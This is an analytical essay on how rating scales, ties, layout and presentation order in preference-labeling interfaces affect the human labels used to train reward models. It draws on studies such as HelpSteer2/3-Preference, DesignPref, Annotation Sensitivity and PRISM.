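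None of these experiments compared columns with a stack, or full text with scrolling panels, and there appear to be no controlled comparisons of either kind for model responses. Comparing existing projects can't isolate the effect of layout, because the projects differ in too many other ways. Position mattered far more in Copilot Arena's stack than in Chatbot Arena's columns, but Copilot Arena's users were writing code, while Chatbot Arena's visitors had come to compare models. A useful experiment would show the same pairs in full and in scrolling panels, and measure whether the longer response wins less often when a panel hides its length.

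## How do the points, ties and wording of a rating scale shape the label?

A rater comparing two responses can record only the verdicts that the scale offers. A rater who finds the long and short sleep answers equally good can say so on a scale that allows ties, but has to pick a winner on one that doesn't. The same opinion can therefore give the reward model two different labels.

### The scales in use

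The simplest scale has two buttons, one for each response. Koo and colleagues gave their workers only these two buttons. Chatbot Arena adds one for a tie and one for "both are bad".

Graded scales also record how much better the winner is. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, had 20 people compare 600 pairs of app screens on four points: A much better, A better, B better and B much better. There is no neutral point. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has six graded options and a seventh, "Neither response is valid". Its guidelines define each one:

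- "Slightly better" is for responses that follow the instructions equally well and are equally correct, but differ a little in clarity or formatting.
- "Better" is for a clear winner when the other response is still appropriate.
- "Much better" is for large differences, for example when one response is correct and the other isn't.
- "Neither response is valid" is for pairs in which both fail badly. In the guidelines' example, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and the responses give 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. The answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day.

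A slider allows finer ratings than a scale with a few points. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, gave raters two sliders for each response, one for support and one for opposition, each from 0 to 100%. The two can't add up to more than 100%, and the screen shows the remainder as hesitation. Du reports that raters agreed more and worked faster with sliders than with a two-way choice or a five-point scale. But only five annotators used each format, so differences between the annotators could explain the result.

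Lewis notes in *Perceived Usability* (2020) that survey answers become more reliable as a scale gains points, but with diminishing returns, and that scales with 7, 11 and 101 points perform about equally well in practice. He adds that the number of points matters much more when there is only one question. Preference labels usually come from one question, so the choice between two points and six may matter more for them than for a long questionnaire.

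### What forced choice does to indifferent raters

A scale without a neutral option forces a choice. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia left out the tie in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to stop annotators from staying neutral and make them look closer at small differences. Peng and colleagues left it out so that raters would express even subtle preferences. Neither project describes a comparison group that could choose a tie, so we don't know whether leaving it out made raters look closer. Both reasons are plausible, though, since choosing a tie is the quickest way to finish a hard comparison.

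Some of the Nvidia annotators apparently wanted the missing tie option. They had to write a short justification for each choice, and 7.6% of the justifications did not state which response was better. In some of those, the annotators wrote that the two responses were equal.

The objection to forced choice is that it records a preference even when the rater has none. Suppose 100 raters find A and B equally good, and 60% of them click Response 2 when forced to choose. The 60% is a made-up figure, larger than most position effects in paid rating. If every rater sees B as Response 2, B wins 60 to 40, and the reward model learns a false score difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

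Now suppose the interface has a tie button and 80 of the raters press it. Of the other 20, 12 pick B and 8 pick A. If the developer drops the ties because a triplet needs a winner and a loser, B's share is again 60% and the false difference is again 0.41. The tie button has removed four fifths of the misleading labels, so they have less influence on a model that also learns from thousands of other pairs, but the remaining labels imply the same difference. Counting each tie as half a win for each response would cut that difference to 0.08.

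| 100 indifferent raters | Forced choice, A–B | Tie button, ties dropped, A–B | Tie button, ties split in half, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always shown as Response 2 | 40–60 | 8–12 | 48–52 |
| Order random for each rater | 50–50 on average | 10–10 on average | 50–50 on average |

With random order, all three methods give a difference of zero on average. Forced choice adds noise, with the count for A typically about five votes away from 50, but it adds no systematic error, so random order removes the strongest objection to it.

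Randomizing the presentation order doesn't reveal that raters were indifferent. On a two-button scale, indifferent raters can produce a 50–50 split, but so can 50 people who love A and 50 who love B. Only a tie button or a graded scale distinguishes that disagreement from indifference.

The scale also affects how large a real preference appears. Suppose 40 raters prefer response A, 20 prefer response B, 40 are indifferent, and the presentation order is random. Forced choice gives 60–40 on average, a score difference of 0.41. If the indifferent raters all press a tie button instead and the developer drops the ties, the count is 40–20 and the difference is 0.69.

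### Instructions for breaking a tie

The wording of the instructions can determine which response indifferent raters choose. Under the *HelpSteer2-Preference* guidelines, annotators who consider two responses otherwise tied should prefer the shorter one. If the 100 indifferent raters follow this rule, the shorter response wins 100 to 0 in either order. In the second example, if A is the longer response, the 40 indifferent raters join the 20 who prefer B, and B wins 60–40. A developer may well want a reward model that favors brevity when all else is equal. The labels then reflect the developer's rule, and randomizing the order can't remove its effect, because the rule depends on the responses' length.

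### Keeping ties in the model

A developer can also keep the ties and change the statistical model. A common extension of the Bradley–Terry model adds a number k, greater than 1, that sets how easily ties occur. If Δ is the score of A minus the score of B, then

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − ln k)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − ln k)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on training video generators, sets k to 5. Equally good responses then tie in two thirds of comparisons and each win one sixth. With Δ = 2, A wins about 60% of the time and B about 3%.

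*Reward Lightning* reports that the plain Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs a sizeable score difference, while the model extended to handle ties keeps their scores close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports gains from modeling ties, and suggests that future work collect human-labeled datasets that include them.

Two models of very different ability can tie on an easy question, such as naming the capital of France. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a study of arena votes, draws were more likely on very easy queries (risk ratio 1.37) and on highly objective ones (1.35). Such a tie is an accurate label for training a reward model, because the two texts are equally good, but it gives a leaderboard little information about the models. Dropping ties also changes the mix of prompts, since it removes easy factual questions more often than others.

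### Rejecting both responses

Raters who choose "Both are bad" or "Neither response is valid" are judging the responses against their own standard, which can change, rather than only against each other as in a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* followed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The share of ties did not change. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner also stayed flat.

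The paper explains this with a threshold rule in which a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. Raising the threshold or looking harder for flaws leads to more rejections but doesn't change which answer is better.

For preference data, the risk comes from how the developer handles rejected pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if even one of its three to five annotators called neither response valid. If five annotators each independently reject 5% of pairs, the project loses 23% of its pairs. If the standard rises until each rejects 10%, it loses 41%, mostly pairs from weaker models and harder prompts. Paid annotators with written guidelines may drift less than the public, but a long project could check for drift by having raters judge a fixed set of old pairs throughout. In the arena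 data, the trend in other models' votes predicted most of each model's own trend, and subtracting it reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### How strength enters training

A developer who collects graded verdicts has to decide what to do with the grades. Many reduce them to a win or a loss. Wang and colleagues compared this with two ways of keeping the strength, which they code as m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If Δ is now the winner's score minus the loser's, the three penalties are:

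- Plain: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled: −m × log σ(Δ)

When the verdict is "much better" and the reward model already puts the winner ahead by 1, the plain penalty is 0.31, the scaled penalty 0.94 and the margin penalty 2.13. The margin penalty is the largest because it treats a lead of 1 as far too small. Wang and colleagues object that such a high penalty on a correct prediction may push the model away from it. If the model puts the winner 3 behind, the plain penalty is 3.05, the margin penalty 6.00 and the scaled penalty 9.15.

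The assumptions are easier to see in the score difference each version eventually produces. The figures below come from minimizing each penalty for 100 labels on one pair.

| Labels from 100 raters | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 "A slightly better", 25 "B slightly better" | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.10 |
| 75 "A much better", 25 "B much better" | 1.10 | 3.70 | 1.10 |
| 60 "A slightly better", 40 "B much better" | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

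The plain penalty assumes that strength carries no information beyond the direction. Every win counts the same.

The margin penalty assumes that the points on the scale are distances between scores. "Much better" lies two score units beyond "slightly better", and the winner should lead by more than the margin m. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons and a lead of 3 to winning 95%, so this is a strong assumption about what raters mean. Coding the options as 0.5, 1 and 1.5 instead would give different scores from the same clicks.

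The scaled penalty treats a stronger preference as more evidence. One "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" ratings, so B wins the last row although 60 of the 100 raters preferred A. Only the ratios between the values of m matter, because doubling every m doubles every penalty and leaves the best scores unchanged.

On RewardBench, the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch scored 91.5 with the plain penalty, 91.5 with the margin penalty and 92.7 with the scaled penalty. When they started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The scaled penalty scored highest both times, which is some evidence that preference strength is useful as a weight.

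The lead is small, though, and the sampling error of one such score is at least half a point. For every version, the researchers also reported whichever of several saved models scored best on RewardBench itself. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes RewardBench as no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because top scores had passed 95% and partly because some of its responses contain accidental cues. In the math pairs, for example, the better and worse responses mark their final answers differently.

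The scaled penalty may also reduce the influence of position a little when the order isn't random, because it gives the least weight to slight preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Response 2's lead over Response 1 was largest among those.

### Whether "much better" means the same to everyone

Both ways of using strength assume that raters mean the same thing by the same point, but the *DesignPref* raters did not. On average they chose the two milder options in about 75% of their judgments, but the share ranged from 6% for one rater to 99.5% for another. If a strong verdict counts double, as it would under a scaled penalty on this four-point scale, the first rater has almost twice the second's influence on the reward model, possibly only because the first has a lower bar for "much better".

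Strong verdicts still carried more information on average. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, analyzed the same 12,000 judgments and found that strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time and weak ones 66.9%. On the log-odds scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses, these rates are 1.25 and 0.70, so a strong choice was worth about 1.8 weak ones. Counting it double is therefore a reasonable rule for the group as a whole, although it misjudges the individual raters at the extremes. (The two papers describe the raters differently. The first calls them professional designers, and the second says that they ranged from students with one interface design course to people with design-related jobs.)

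Projects can also differ in how they use a scale. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, verdicts on general, science and code prompts peak near "Response 1 is better" and "Response 2 is better", while verdicts on prompts in other languages have a single peak around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, the vendor for the first three categories, may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments than Translated, the vendor for the multilingual prompts, trained its own to give. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

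Neither explanation alone fits every case. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose verdicts form one hump around zero. Verdicts on the code prompts form two humps, even though those prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. Whatever the reason, a margin of 2 would not have meant the same thing across these subsets.

Written definitions help a developer explain what a point should mean, but they don't guarantee that raters agree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement was 0.489 before Wang and colleagues filtered the verdicts and 0.878 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Much of the consistency in the released labels therefore comes from the filtering.

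### The left end of the scale and the left side of the screen

A graded scale usually lists the options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". If the scale runs from left to right and the screen shows Response 1 on the left, the left-hand response always matches the left end of the scale, so a rater drawn to either will produce extra wins for Response 1. Copilot Arena had the same problem because the top completion always had the easier key.

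Random order spreads both pulls evenly over the two texts, so neither favors a particular response. But it can't separate them. A collector who wants to know why the left response wins, or whether it would still win with a different scale, has to vary the direction of the scale as well. Let p be the advantage of the response on the left of the screen and s the advantage of whichever response the left end of the scale stands for. The log-odds that a rater prefers A are then:

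| | Left end of the scale means the left response | Left end of the scale means the right response |
|---|---|---|
| A on the left of the screen | Δ + p + s | Δ + p − s |
| A on the right of the screen | Δ − p − s | Δ − p + s |

Suppose the responses are equally good on average, and the left one wins 56% of comparisons with the usual scale and 52% with the reversed one. In log-odds, these are 0.24 and 0.08. Half their sum, 0.16, is p, and half their difference, 0.08, is s, so two thirds of the apparent position effect with the usual scale comes from the screen and a third from the scale. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 56% and 52% requires about 2,400 judgments with each scale direction, and more if each rater contributes many judgments.

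Raters expect the left end of the scale to go with the response on the left, so a rater who doesn't notice that the scale is reversed will record the opposite of what they meant. If that happens in 7% of judgments, a true 80% preference shows up as 75.8%.

### How strong is the pull to the left?

The 7% is close to the result of a well-controlled experiment on scale direction. Lewis (2019), in *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats*, randomly assigned IBM employees to one of four versions of a 12-question survey about the company's email software, IBM Notes, with seven response options per question. Agreement increased from left to right in two versions and from right to left in the other two. For each direction, one version labeled every point in words and the other used numbers.

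Neither the direction of the scale nor its labels had a significant effect on the average ratings in the 546 responses analyzed (p = 0.69 and p = 0.97, respectively). The average ratings for the two directions differed by about 1% of the scale's range, in favor of the end shown on the left.

However, Lewis had removed 22 of the 568 people who completed the survey because their scores differed by more than 50 points out of 100 from their answers to two other questionnaires in the same session. He assumed they had misread a scale. Of the 22, 21 had seen a version that ran from right to left. They made up 7.3% of the people who saw such a version, while only 0.4% of the others were removed. Direction mattered little after these removals, but Lewis could identify the suspected misreadings only because he had other answers to compare. Preference labels usually come without other answers that could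 be used for this check.

Older studies seemed to show a much stronger pull to the left. An early review by MeasuringU, the user-research firm where Lewis later worked, put it at about 7.5% of the scale's range. The firm later re-examined six papers published between 1929 and 2019. In one, every student answered the version with the positive end on the left first and the reversed version five weeks later. People tend to give lower scores the second time even when the form is the same, so the design could not separate the effect of scale direction from that of session order. Another study tested ten questions but based its argument on the three with significant results. Four of the papers gave usable estimates. Three showed a pull to the left of 1% to 2% and one showed a pull to the right of 2.5%, for an average of 0.6% to the left.

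A larger body of survey work contradicts this. Smyth, Israel and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings*, cite a review of 150 questions in 11 studies, where reversing the scale shifted average ratings by 3.2% to 16.7% of its length. MeasuringU criticized some of the studies they cite. But in their own randomized experiment, respondents chose options more often when those options came at the start of the scale, on all eight questions in four surveys.

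The effect was much stronger in vertical lists. When "very dissatisfied" came first, the odds of choosing it over "very satisfied" rose two- to threefold in the five questions with horizontal options, and 18- to 43-fold in the three with vertical ones. Hardly anyone is very dissatisfied in these surveys, so a few satisfied people who clicked the top option without reading it could produce ratios of this size.

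Smyth and colleagues also asked some people how "satisfied or dissatisfied" they were and others how "dissatisfied or satisfied". The wording changed the answers to four questions that shared a grid. People chose "very dissatisfied" most often when the question named satisfaction first and the scale started with dissatisfaction, which again looks like misreading. In preference labeling, the equivalent mistake would be to put the question "Is Response 1 or Response 2 better?" above a scale that starts with Response 2.

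These results only partly transfer to preference labels, because people expect the good end of a satisfaction scale to come first, but a preference scale has no good end. The surveys still show that small effects need attention here. The average verdict in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is +0.065 on a scale from −3 to +3. That is 1.1% of the range, about the size of the difference Lewis found too small to matter. The average favors Response 2, so if the annotators' screen listed the options in the published order, a pull towards the first option would have hidden part of the position effect.

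In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the verdicts on code lean towards Response 1 by 2.1% of the scale's range. The other subsets used the same options but lean slightly towards Response 2, so a constant pull towards one end of the scale can't fully explain the lean on code.

To separate the effect of scale direction from that of response order, a collector should choose each rater's scale direction once and keep it, because raters can easily misread a scale that flips between comparisons. The collector can still randomize the order of the responses for every pair. Reversed scales cause more errors, so it makes sense to give them only to a small, randomly chosen group of raters.

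## Can randomization remove the influence of the interface, as it does for order?

Randomizing order works because any effect of being on the left applies to response A in one order and to response B in the other, so it cancels on average. Layouts and rating scales have no opposite version that would cancel their effects, and changing a response's length requires rewriting it. Someone collecting labels can still randomize all of these, but averaging over them won't necessarily remove their influence.

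### Three averages for the same two answers

The long sleep answer wins 78% of comparisons when it is on the left and 68% when it is on the right, which correspond to score leads of 1.27 and 0.75. Position therefore adds 0.26 to the lead on the left and subtracts 0.26 on the right, and the midpoint, 1.01, excludes this effect. The collector doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each order, because only equal weights treat the two responses alike.

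Suppose the order is random, and the long answer wins 60% of the time when the page shows both answers in full but 45% when short scrolling panels hide its lower half. If a coin flip decides each rater's layout, the long answer wins 52.5% overall. That figure is correct for an even mixture of the two layouts, but each rater saw only one. It also depends on which layouts the collector includes and how many raters get each. If fewer than a third of the raters get the full page, the short answer wins more often. If the collector adds a third layout in which the long answer wins 42% of the time, and divides the raters equally, the long answer's overall share drops to 49%. A collector who uses only the full page gets 60%, which is correct for that layout only.

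The effect of length is even harder to isolate. Suppose raters prefer the long answer by 0.6, with 0.2 of that lead due to their taste for length itself and 0.4 due to the extra advice. To measure the effect of length, the collector cuts the long answer to the size of the short one and randomly decides which raters see the cut version. The cut removes the 0.2 for length but also 0.3 for advice, so the lead falls to 0.1 and length appears to account for 0.5. The collector could instead pad the short answer with repetition. The short answer then gains 0.2 for length but loses 0.3 for tedium, so the lead grows to 0.7 and length appears to do harm. With random assignment, both experiments correctly measure the effect of the rewrite, but both rewrites change more than length.

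| Cause | What the coin decides | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation order | Which response comes first | The preference with the advantage of the slot cancelled |
| Layout and rating scale | Which version a rater gets | The preference over the versions tried, in the shares the collector chose |
| Length and formatting | Which rewrite a rater reads | The effect of the rewrite, including any change in quality |

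One formula can hold both the advantage of a slot and the weights that a layout changes. Let d be the difference between A and B in some quality, w the weight that raters give this quality on a particular interface, and s a number that is +1 when A is on the left and −1 when A is on the right:

log-odds that A wins = w × d + δ × s

Random order makes s average to zero, which removes δ but leaves w as it was.

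Some parts of the interface, such as the easier key in Copilot Arena, also favor one slot, so their effects are part of δ and randomizing the order removes them too.

### Five rating screens for the same tweets

Random assignment does let a collector measure how an interface affects labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each person to one of five screens for rating tweets. Each person used the same screen throughout and labeled up to 50 tweets. All five screens asked whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language, with the same definitions and examples. Three people on each screen labeled each of the 3,000 tweets, which gave about 9,000 judgments per screen.

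| Screen | How it asked | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both questions on one screen, with "neither" as an option | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

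The share of tweets labeled hate speech was a quarter higher on screen D than on screen A, although the tweets were the same. The five groups also had similar demographics, so the screens are the most likely cause of the larger gaps. Some of the smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech between B and C. Treating all the judgments as independent gives a t-statistic of only about 2, and accounting for the dependence between judgments from the same person should lower it further. The seven-point gap in offensive language between A and B is nearly ten standard errors by the same rough estimate, so it can remain significant after a large correction.

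The experiment doesn't show why the screens produced different labels. People on screen A may have ticked one box and moved on, or the hate speech option may have drawn clicks because it came first. Seeing both categories together may have made people think harder about the boundary between them. Kern and colleagues say they should have included a version of A with the options reversed to measure the effect of option order. They suspect that fatigue lowered the quality of the second pass on D and E but did not test for it.

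Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) on the same two questions. With both questions on one screen, people marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With two screens and hate speech first, the shares were 46.6% and 35.4%. With offensive language first, the printed shares are 39.3% for hate speech and 33.8% for offensive language. Kern and colleagues describe this as the converse of the hate-speech-first result, but that would be true only if the last two figures were swapped.

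The single screen in the earlier experiment produced the highest share of offensive language, but the single screen in the later experiment produced the lowest. A collector therefore can't measure a screen's effect once and apply the correction to later projects.

### What the models learned from each screen

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate BERT model, a small language model often used for classification, on the labels from each of the five screens. Each training set had the same 2,250 tweets. They tested every model on 750 other tweets, comparing its predictions with the labels from each screen in turn, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

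Models did not predict labels from the screen they were trained on better than labels from the other screens. We would expect such an advantage if each screen had led its model to learn a separate idea of hate speech. Some sets of labels were harder for every model to predict. For example, models of offensive language did worse on labels from screen A than on most others, and worse on D than on E. The screen therefore affected measured accuracy through the test labels as well as the training labels, so someone who tested on a single screen could mistake a property of the screen for a property of the model.

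The model trained on A differed most from the others in its offensive-language predictions. Its agreement with the other four was only 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models trained on B, C, D and E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90.

For preference labels, the most useful measure is probably how well a model ranks tweets. Given one tweet that an annotator marked as hate speech and one that an annotator did not, the models scored the marked tweet higher 79.4% to 80.6% of the time, depending on the screen used to collect their training labels. For offensive language, they did so 84.6% to 86.6% of the time. The screens changed how readily people applied a label far more than they changed how the tweets ranked.

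This is encouraging for pairwise data, because a shift that applies equally to both responses cancels out when a rater compares them. A change in the weights remains, and an experiment on yes-or-no labels for single tweets can't show how common such changes are in comparisons.

### The same design for preference labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did something similar for preferences by having people judge the same driving-game routes with different information on the screen. A collector could copy the five-screen design directly for responses from a language model. Each rater would be randomly assigned one layout, keep it throughout, and judge the same pairs as the other raters in random order. The collector would then train one reward model per layout and test each on the labels from every layout.

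Kern and colleagues compared each tweet's majority label across screens and found agreement between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. They had no second group of three people on the same screen, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the screens. Two independent groups per screen would show how much groups disagree even when the screen is the same.

Such an experiment needs many raters, which randomizing order doesn't. Each rater sees some pairs in each order, so differences between raters cancel when the collector compares orders. But each rater keeps the same layout, so those differences remain when the collector compares layouts. Suppose the longer response wins 55% of the time in one layout and 50% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the collector needs about 1,600 independent judgments per layout. But if raters' personal rates of choosing the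 longer response vary with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and each rater makes 50 judgments, the collector needs about 108 raters, or 5,400 judgments, per layout.

### The case for random order and one standard interface

Someone collecting preference labels could reasonably decide that random order and one well-tested interface are enough. A reward model learns from comparisons, and the two responses in each comparison appear on the same screen. When their order is random, any advantage the screen gives the left response can't systematically go to the stronger model or to whichever text came first in the file, so the comparison is fair under the stated rules.

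Randomizing the layout wouldn't make the result neutral, because the average would depend on which layouts the researchers built. It would also split the data among the layouts, require more software, and cause the kind of mistakes that reversed scales cause in surveys. A single interface is easier to describe, and another team can use it to repeat the work.

Some evidence also suggests that the choice of interface matters little for rankings. Models trained on labels from the five tweet screens ranked tweets about equally well. In Song and colleagues' translation experiment, three ways of asking raters led to nearly the same winners among translation systems.

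On this view, the remaining influence is noise that averages out as labels accumulate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels are not genuine preferences, but they accept part of this view. They say that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be defensible.

The claim about noise holds only for errors that don't consistently favor one kind of answer. If the long answer wins 60% of comparisons on the standard page but would win 55% under the conditions the developer cares about, more labels only make the developer more confident in the 60% figure.

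### Preferences that people build while answering

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the deeper objection that, for some items, there may be no preference for the labels to converge on. In a classic result they cite, people chose A over B but rated B higher when they scored the options separately.

They write each answer as a function of the item and the condition (timing, wording, order and instructions). A single answer per item, from one condition, doesn't show whether the annotator has any preference about the item. They propose asking again under a different condition to see whether the answer changes.

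For repeated items, they used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of near-identical prompts rated by the same person, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 involved an identical response, so some of the differences could be reasonable reactions to different texts. An appendix gives 54.9% for 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, but this larger set may include different replies to one prompt. PRISM raters were clearly inconsistent at times, but neither percentage reliably measures how often.

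The strictest set contains 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The researchers sorted these by reading them:

- In 25 cases, they saw no plausible basis for any preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14 cases, they thought the person had built a preference on the spot. A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can look balanced or evasive.
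- In four cases, they suspected a failure of reading or of the task, such as a rating of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- In one case, they saw a real but unsettled opinion.

All 44 cases were already inconsistent when they entered the analysis, so the proportions describe inconsistent answers and not answers in general.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests would be. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, which gave 281 comparisons between two ratings by the same person. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a close paraphrase.

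The effect on group averages was mixed. For a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of people moved by more than 30 points, but the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Movements in opposite directions nearly cancelled, as defenders of a standard interface would expect. For the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not remove that 15-point gap, because it comes from the wording. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is typical, and the two reactor requests are arguably not quite equivalent.

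Neither dataset tests presentation order. Ghafouri and colleagues define order consistency as the share of pairs on which an annotator gives the same verdict when the responses are swapped, and they recommend measuring it, but their experiments cover only repetition and rewording. Their data are also ratings of single items, and a 15-point shift in a rating need not reverse a choice between two responses.

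### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on a richer statistical model, with separate terms for annotators and items, to absorb the inconsistency, because different failures need different treatment. They say developers should drop answers with no preference behind them, but that answers that depend on wording may still be informative. They also argue that the errors lean in one direction and so don't simply average out. Their best evidence is that in PluriHarms, less consistent people were also more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that changing the screen would make any one person more lenient.

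Carelessness is a simpler explanation for the same data. The researchers answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and type of content. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 could have been careless both times. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what a person was thinking.

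They answer the complaint about cost with a small design that repeats 5% of the items. In a project of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, this adds 500 judgments, or $250. They also expect human judgments to stay important for safety, personalization and evaluation, even if developers come to rely more on automatically checked rewards. They concede that nobody knows how common these failures are across RLHF data, or whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

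### Labeling as measurement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe the disagreement more exactly with a statistical framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They treat a label as a reading from an imperfect instrument, as survey researchers have long treated answers to questions. In their model, a label depends on the item's true value, the item's difficulty, the annotator's habits and the annotator's momentary state. A second version lets each annotator have a personal true value, made up of a shared part and a stable individual deviation.

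They tested it on 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, errors were more likely on ambiguous pairs, with an odds ratio of 9. When they counted only labels that their own annotators later rejected, errors were less likely on ambiguous pairs (odds ratio 0.68), as people tended to stand by their reading of an ambiguous sentence even when others read it differently.

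Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth, but their own diagnostic is less clear. It tests whether variation due to the person who wrote the label, and to particular pairings of writer and judge, is much larger than variation due to the sentences. The estimates were 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for pairings, compared with 0.94 for sentences. The largest source of variation was how strict each judge was, at 1.16, though that estimate is imprecise because there were only four judges. A mixture of shared difficulty and personal standards seems a fairer reading.

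The framework has no term for the interface, and its developers leave task and order effects to future work. Adding one shows what a collector can and can't learn. Write the score difference between two responses as a true value plus an effect of the layout:

measured difference = true difference + effect of the layout

In the earlier example, the long answer's 60% on the full page corresponds to a measured difference of 0.41. This could be a true difference of 0.41 with no layout effect, or a true difference of 0.10 with a layout effect of 0.31, and no number of labels from one layout can distinguish the two. Adding the scrolling panels gives a second measurement of −0.20, which shows that the two layouts differ by 0.61. But the true difference could still be 0.41, −0.20 or anything else, so treating the midpoint, 0.10, as the true value is the collector's choice.

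The same gap exists for order, where the two measurements were 1.27 and 0.75, but there the midpoint is justified because position helps each response in turn.

### Is there a preference apart from any interface?

If people have a preference before they see the interface, the effects of layout are errors that a better instrument could reduce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues work on this assumption, taking a person's underlying reward as fixed and using training and displays to change how the person expresses it. Kern and colleagues leave the matter open. They write that the effects of the screen are noise if each tweet has one true label, but that if the answers from different screens are equally valid, changing the screen changes the concept itself.

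Each description may be right for different pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, and unstable for contested or unfamiliar questions. A rater who knows the time in Singapore will reject a wrong answer in any layout, but may have no settled view on whether a reply about a bereavement should offer advice, so the layout can influence that choice more.

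A collector can test how much the layout matters by having some raters judge the same pairs twice in one layout, weeks apart, and having others switch layouts in between. Suppose raters repeat their first verdict 80% of the time in the same layout. If they repeat it 79% of the time after a switch, the collector has little reason to worry about which layout defines the truth. If they repeat it only 65% of the time, many verdicts depend on the layout, and the collector has to choose between the layouts on other grounds. Consistency does not prove that the labels measure the right thing. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "full of information" would pass the test, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out about their own method.

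### Will anyone read the model's answers the way raters did?

Even if people construct their preferences while answering, raters and users should construct similar ones if they read responses under the same conditions. A standard interface could then give the developer all the information it needs. But raters usually see two responses, while most chatbot users see one, and raters also know that their choices have a purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted their judgments, sometimes against their own view, when they believed their answers would train a system.

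An older study of emotion in speech shows how the conditions in which ratings are collected can differ from those in which they are used. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, recorded 28 people talking about themselves and cut the recordings into clips. Workers rated how excited and how positive the speaker sounded. Some heard the clips of a monologue in their original order, while others heard clips from all speakers in random order.

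Ratings in the original sequence were 3% to 8% closer to the speakers' own reports of their feelings, but ratings in the random sequence agreed more with each other. A program that heard one clip at a time predicted positivity better when trained on the random-sequence labels, with an error of 1.13 compared with 1.20. For excitement, the difference went the other way but could have been due to chance. The speakers had described their feelings once per section of the recording, not once per clip, which probably favors workers who heard a whole section in sequence.

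Here, randomizing the sequence took away information that a listener in an ordinary conversation would have had. The labels became more uniform but further from the speakers' own accounts. For positivity, the random sequence gave better results on the two checks that collectors most often have, agreement among raters and accuracy on held-out labels. A developer might still choose it for software that processes isolated clips, but probably not for software that follows a whole conversation.

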